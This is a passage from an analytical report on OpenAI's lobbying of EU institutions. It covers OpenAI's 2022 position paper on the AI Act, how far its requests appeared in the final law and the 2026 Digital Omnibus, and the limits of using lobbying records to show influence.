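A count of meetings gives Altman's conversation with the Commission's president the same weight as a video call between a junior lobbyist and a head of unit. EU meeting lists also omit how long each meeting lasted, so a company that sends one lobbyist to five short meetings will appear more active than one whose chief executive spends an afternoon with a Commissioner.

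Counts of meetings by subject depend on the words officials choose. OpenAI's meeting with Ribera's office was listed as "Competition policy and Digital Markets Act", which contains no AI term, so the search that the Observatory used for Parliament in 2023 would have missed it. The problem has grown since the Commission stopped sorting its meetings by topic in 2024. Transparency International EU's *New data more corporate access* (2025) found 492 meetings mentioning digital policy, but warned that without the categories its count for climate could be much too low.

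Company names cause similar trouble. Gennet's request lists the company as "OpenAI OpCo, LLC", the German and Irish registers list OpenAI Ireland Ltd, and an MEP may type "ChatGPT". The Supervisor's agenda gives OpenAI's Transparency Register number, 672219746759-76, which is safer than a name for searching the Commission's data. The number is less useful for searching Parliament's data because of how MEPs record names.

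Companies also lobby through trade associations and think tanks. In March 2024 Vestager's cabinet met BSA, a trade association for software companies, and the meeting is recorded under BSA's name rather than its members' names. Raphaël Kergueno of Transparency International EU told Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario that a company that is "smart in Brussels" also gets such groups to argue for its position. A count of meetings under OpenAI's name leaves out any lobbying these groups did for it, but adding every meeting held by every association it belongs to would include many that had nothing to do with AI.

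Before 2025, meetings with staff below director-general rarely became public unless someone requested the documents. OpenAI's two meetings in 2022 are known through such requests. Meeting lists also leave out written lobbying. In September 2022, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper on the AI Act, which became public only when Perrigo obtained it. Released documents can also wrongly suggest that a meeting took place. In *Exchanges with OpenAI*, da Silva (2023) asked the Commission's justice department for its records on the company. The department released a briefing for Commissioner Didier Reynders's trip to Washington, which shows that officials prepared for the subject but doesn't establish that Reynders met OpenAI.

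OpenAI's meetings with Parliament are harder to check because freedom of information requests can't force individual MEPs to disclose what was said. Most of the available information about the seven meetings in 2023 comes from MEPs who chose to talk. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, told the Observatory that OpenAI had demonstrated what ChatGPT could do. The Observatory says such demonstrations are a recurring feature of the company's lobby meetings.

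EU records also leave out Altman's meetings with heads of government in 2023. Ireland's lobby register, Lobbying.ie, shows a few other national contacts, reported by lobbyists rather than officials. One return lists virtual meetings on 13 January and 18 March, which must have been in 2025 or later because OpenAI Ireland joined the register in November 2024. Another lists a one-hour, in-person meeting at the annual conference of IDA, the Irish agency that attracts foreign investment.

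Even national registers may miss less formal contacts. For example, OpenAI's talks with Irish officials in autumn 2024 began at a dinner during an AI industry event in Galway, according to The Currency's *OpenAI and Ireland* (2025).

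## Whether the records show influence on the AI Act

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argue that tech companies used money and access to weaken the AI Act. They say companies got privileged access to officials, asked for changes, and saw the text change in their favour. In *Byte by byte*, the Observatory concluded that Big Tech had "largely succeeded" in keeping much-needed requirements off foundation models. The Dutch research group SOMO interviewed the Observatory's Bram Vranken for *Innovation or irrelevance* and wrote there that "the lobby effort worked".

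In 2023, OpenAI had access to EU officials as senior as the Commission's president. But meeting lists and budgets don't show what a company asked for. The best evidence of what OpenAI asked for is a set of documents that Time published in June 2023.

### What OpenAI asked for

The AI Act puts its strictest duties, such as human oversight and traceability, on "high-risk" AI, which includes systems used in recruitment and education. According to the Commission's record of its June 2022 meeting with OpenAI, the company worried that the law would count general-purpose systems as high-risk. A Commission source told Perrigo that officials came away thinking OpenAI feared overregulation, but said the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

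OpenAI did so three months later, in its paper to Commission and Council officials. Its main request concerned a French proposal in the Council that would let the provider of a general-purpose system avoid the high-risk duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions. The provider would lose the exemption if it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this rewarded companies for not looking for misuse. It suggested exempting providers that ruled out high-risk uses, regularly assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against it. OpenAI also wrote that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, "is not a high-risk system" by itself.

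The paper contained three other requests:

- A draft amendment in Parliament would have made AI high-risk if it produced text that could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". OpenAI wanted to drop this and rely on the Act's rules on disclosing AI-generated content, which legislators could extend to require watermarks, for example.
- High-risk systems need a new conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, after any substantial modification. OpenAI wanted to exempt changes made for safety. It conceded in a footnote that, as a general-purpose provider, it might not need such assessments at all.
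- OpenAI wanted narrower definitions of high-risk uses in employment and education, so that they would not cover drafting a job description or exam questions for a person to review.

OpenAI told Perrigo that it had written the paper "at the request of policymakers in the E.U." and that the Act had since "evolved substantially". The register's exemption for requested information may not cover the paper, because the paper also contained proposed legal wording.

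The trade association DigitalEurope (2026) made the general case for this kind of input in a reply to the Observatory, writing that machinery makers, health technology companies and energy operators face significant compliance problems, and that its recommendations aim at "workability, legal certainty and proportionality". OpenAI's point about the misuse clause is a good example, because the clause did create a bad incentive and a company running such a system was well placed to notice it. The proposed replacement also suited OpenAI, which already did what the new conditions required. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, who read the paper for Perrigo, summed it up as "trust us to self-regulate".

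### What happened to the requests

The table compares OpenAI's requests with Parliament's June 2023 position and the law as adopted in 2024.

| OpenAI's request | Parliament's position | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose systems not high-risk by default | Matches, but adds duties for foundation models | Matches, but adds duties for general-purpose models |
| Realistic generated content not high-risk for that reason alone | Matches | Matches; providers must mark generated content |
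| No new assessment after safety updates | No matching change reported | No general exemption |
| Drafting job descriptions and exam questions not high-risk | Exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions | Similar exemption, which providers assess themselves |

Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for" when the amendment on generated content was dropped. Leufer said the exemption for systems that merely assist decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

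However, OpenAI sent its paper to the Commission and the Council, whereas the changes Perrigo describes were in Parliament's text. OpenAI may have made the same requests in its meetings with MEPs. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, told the Observatory that OpenAI had called for "flexibility". In late 2022 the Council proposed applying some high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, though it left the details to the Commission. The Council, which is known to have received the paper, therefore moved less towards OpenAI's position on the main request than Parliament did.

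Parliament's text also contained duties that OpenAI had not requested. Article 28b required providers of foundation models to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Providers of generative models also had to disclose that content was AI-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported making foundation models a separate category, but this does not show that it supported every duty attached to that category.

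The final law still placed binding duties on providers of general-purpose models. They must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with exceptions for some open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, must also test the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) covers these additional duties in a separate chapter.

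SOMO's account is therefore misleading where it describes self-regulation through codes of conduct as the version that prevailed in December 2023. The code of practice is voluntary, but it helps companies comply with duties that bind them whether or not they sign. In *A Primer on the EU AI Act*, OpenAI calls signing the code a step in its compliance plan. On its help page *EU AI Act*, OpenAI says it publishes training summaries "in accordance with our obligations".

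Whether lobbying weakened the law depends partly on what the final law is compared with. According to SOMO, the Commission's original proposal did not cover general-purpose AI, so the final law was stricter than the proposal, but it was weaker than the March 2023 idea of treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. In *Coded for Privileged Access*, the Observatory writes that the December 2023 negotiations "severely watered down" most binding obligations on general-purpose AI.

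Industry also failed to get some of the changes it wanted. Google and Microsoft wanted to remove the copyright disclosure duty, but the law still requires a summary of training content. Microsoft wanted transparency rules to cover only images, audio and video, while Google wanted them to cover only deepfakes. The final duty to mark AI-generated content also covers text, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

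### Who else wanted the same changes

Google and Microsoft had also argued for OpenAI's main request, that the strictest duties should fall on companies that use AI for a high-risk purpose, not on those that build general-purpose systems. In March 2023 Microsoft told the Commission to regulate "the risk of the applications and not [...] the technology".

The US government made a similar argument in October 2022. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) quotes the government's warning that applying the risk-management duties to all general-purpose providers would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible". One reason the government gave was that providers may not know how customers use their systems. In August 2023 it sent the EU suggested edits, including one under which outside experts checking foundation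 models need only be "sufficiently" independent. Criticism also came from outside industry and government. In August 2022, before OpenAI sent its paper, an article for the American think tank Brookings (2022) called part of the Council's plan for general-purpose AI harmful.

Some MEPs had their own objections to the March 2023 proposal. Axel Voss, a German conservative, said that it would classify many activities "that are not risky at all" as high-risk. His group's votes mattered for a majority, so the proposal might have failed even if OpenAI had not lobbied.

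After June 2023, much of the resistance came from European governments. France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models in the trilogue that November, and Parliament's negotiators walked out. France hoped to build its own AI industry around Mistral AI, a start-up founded that spring. Vranken's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (Social Europe, 2023) reports that Mistral opened a Brussels lobbying office over the summer and put Cédric O, a former French digital minister, in charge of EU relations. O also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of "disproportionate compliance costs".

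The Observatory treats these European companies as allies of Big Tech and points out that Mistral's founders had worked for Google and Meta. But Mistral and the French government had their own reasons to want lighter rules, and OpenAI would have benefited from those rules whether or not it had lobbied for them.

The Observatory also obtained lobbying papers that companies sent to member states during the trilogue, when negotiators settled the text. The papers it describes came from Google, Microsoft and Meta. Meta's 134-page paper set its preferred wording beside the three institutions' versions. The Observatory quotes no comparable paper from OpenAI, so OpenAI's requests during the trilogue are largely unknown.

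If OpenAI had sent nothing, officials would still have heard its main argument from larger companies and from Washington. OpenAI may have had extra weight in 2023 because ChatGPT was so widely discussed, but ChatGPT's success also hurt its case. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) says the popularity of systems like ChatGPT surprised EU legislators, and the Observatory says the excitement intensified the debate about regulating them.

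### The Digital Omnibus comparison

The dispute resumed on 19 November 2025, when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to loosen several digital laws, including the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Two months later, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compared the proposals with lobbying papers from Google, Microsoft, Meta and several trade associations. It never names OpenAI. If OpenAI belongs to any of these associations, it may have supported their demands, but the comparison can't show whether it did.

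Some of the matches are close. DigitalEurope wanted to abolish the registration of AI systems, and Dot Europe, another association, wanted to exempt systems whose providers had judged them not to be high-risk. The Commission proposed that exemption. Other matches are looser. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse requests for personal data that took "disproportionate effort" to answer. The Commission instead focused on the person's motive, and proposed letting companies refuse people who abused the right to make such requests for purposes other than data protection.

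The two groups attribute some of the changes to others. The German government lobbied for the limit on data requests, though the groups argue that tech companies were behind the idea. They also write that insurers' lobbying seems to have been decisive in loosening the rules on automated decisions.

Parliament and the Council then changed the AI part considerably. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the EU published it on 24 July as Regulation 2026/1744. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) traces where the main changes came from:

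- **Delay:** DigitalEurope and CCIA, another tech association, wanted the high-risk rules to start at least 12 months after standards or guidance became available. The Commission also tied the start to the availability of standards. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 16 months later than planned, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.
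- **Sensitive data:** The Commission would have let companies use it to correct bias where "necessary". Parliament and the Council changed this to "strictly necessary".
- **New bans:** The law now prohibits AI systems for making sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material, which the Commission had not proposed.
- **Supervision:** The Commission's AI Office alone will supervise most systems built on the same company's general-purpose model. That would normally include ChatGPT.

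Industry got its delay but not the end of registration. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes keeping registration but with a shorter form. The core duties on general-purpose models, which matter most to OpenAI, did not change, according to Your AI Reference's *EU AI Act omnibus political agreement*.

Even a close match between a demand and a text does not prove that one caused the other, because officials and companies may be responding to the same problem. Parliament's summary justifies the delay by the need to have standards in place, which was also the industry's argument. In *KI-Lobbying im transatlantischen Vergleich*, Von Eynern and Schnock see a probable link between the proposals and the tech sector's growing lobbying budgets, but they also describe economic weakness and geopolitical pressure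 that pushed the Commission towards deregulation in the same years. A comparison that starts from the Commission's proposals and looks for similar demands will also tend to miss the demands that failed.

A company may also adapt its demands to what negotiators are already considering. On 13 October 2023, Microsoft asked member states to regulate only the most capable foundation models. Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for such models. The Observatory took this as a sign that Microsoft had inside information. If so, the negotiators' draft probably shaped Microsoft's demand, and someone who later compared the two texts could wrongly credit Microsoft with the idea. An official's note explaining why a passage changed would be much stronger evidence of influence, but Perrigo reports no such note about OpenAI's requests.

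The data protection part of the omnibus is not yet law. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that on 21 October 2026 the Council agreed a position that keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had proposed changing. But the position would also make more personal data available for AI training, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). OpenAI could benefit from that as a developer of AI models. The demands for more training data that the Observatory and LobbyControl quote came from CCIA, DigitalEurope and Dot Europe.
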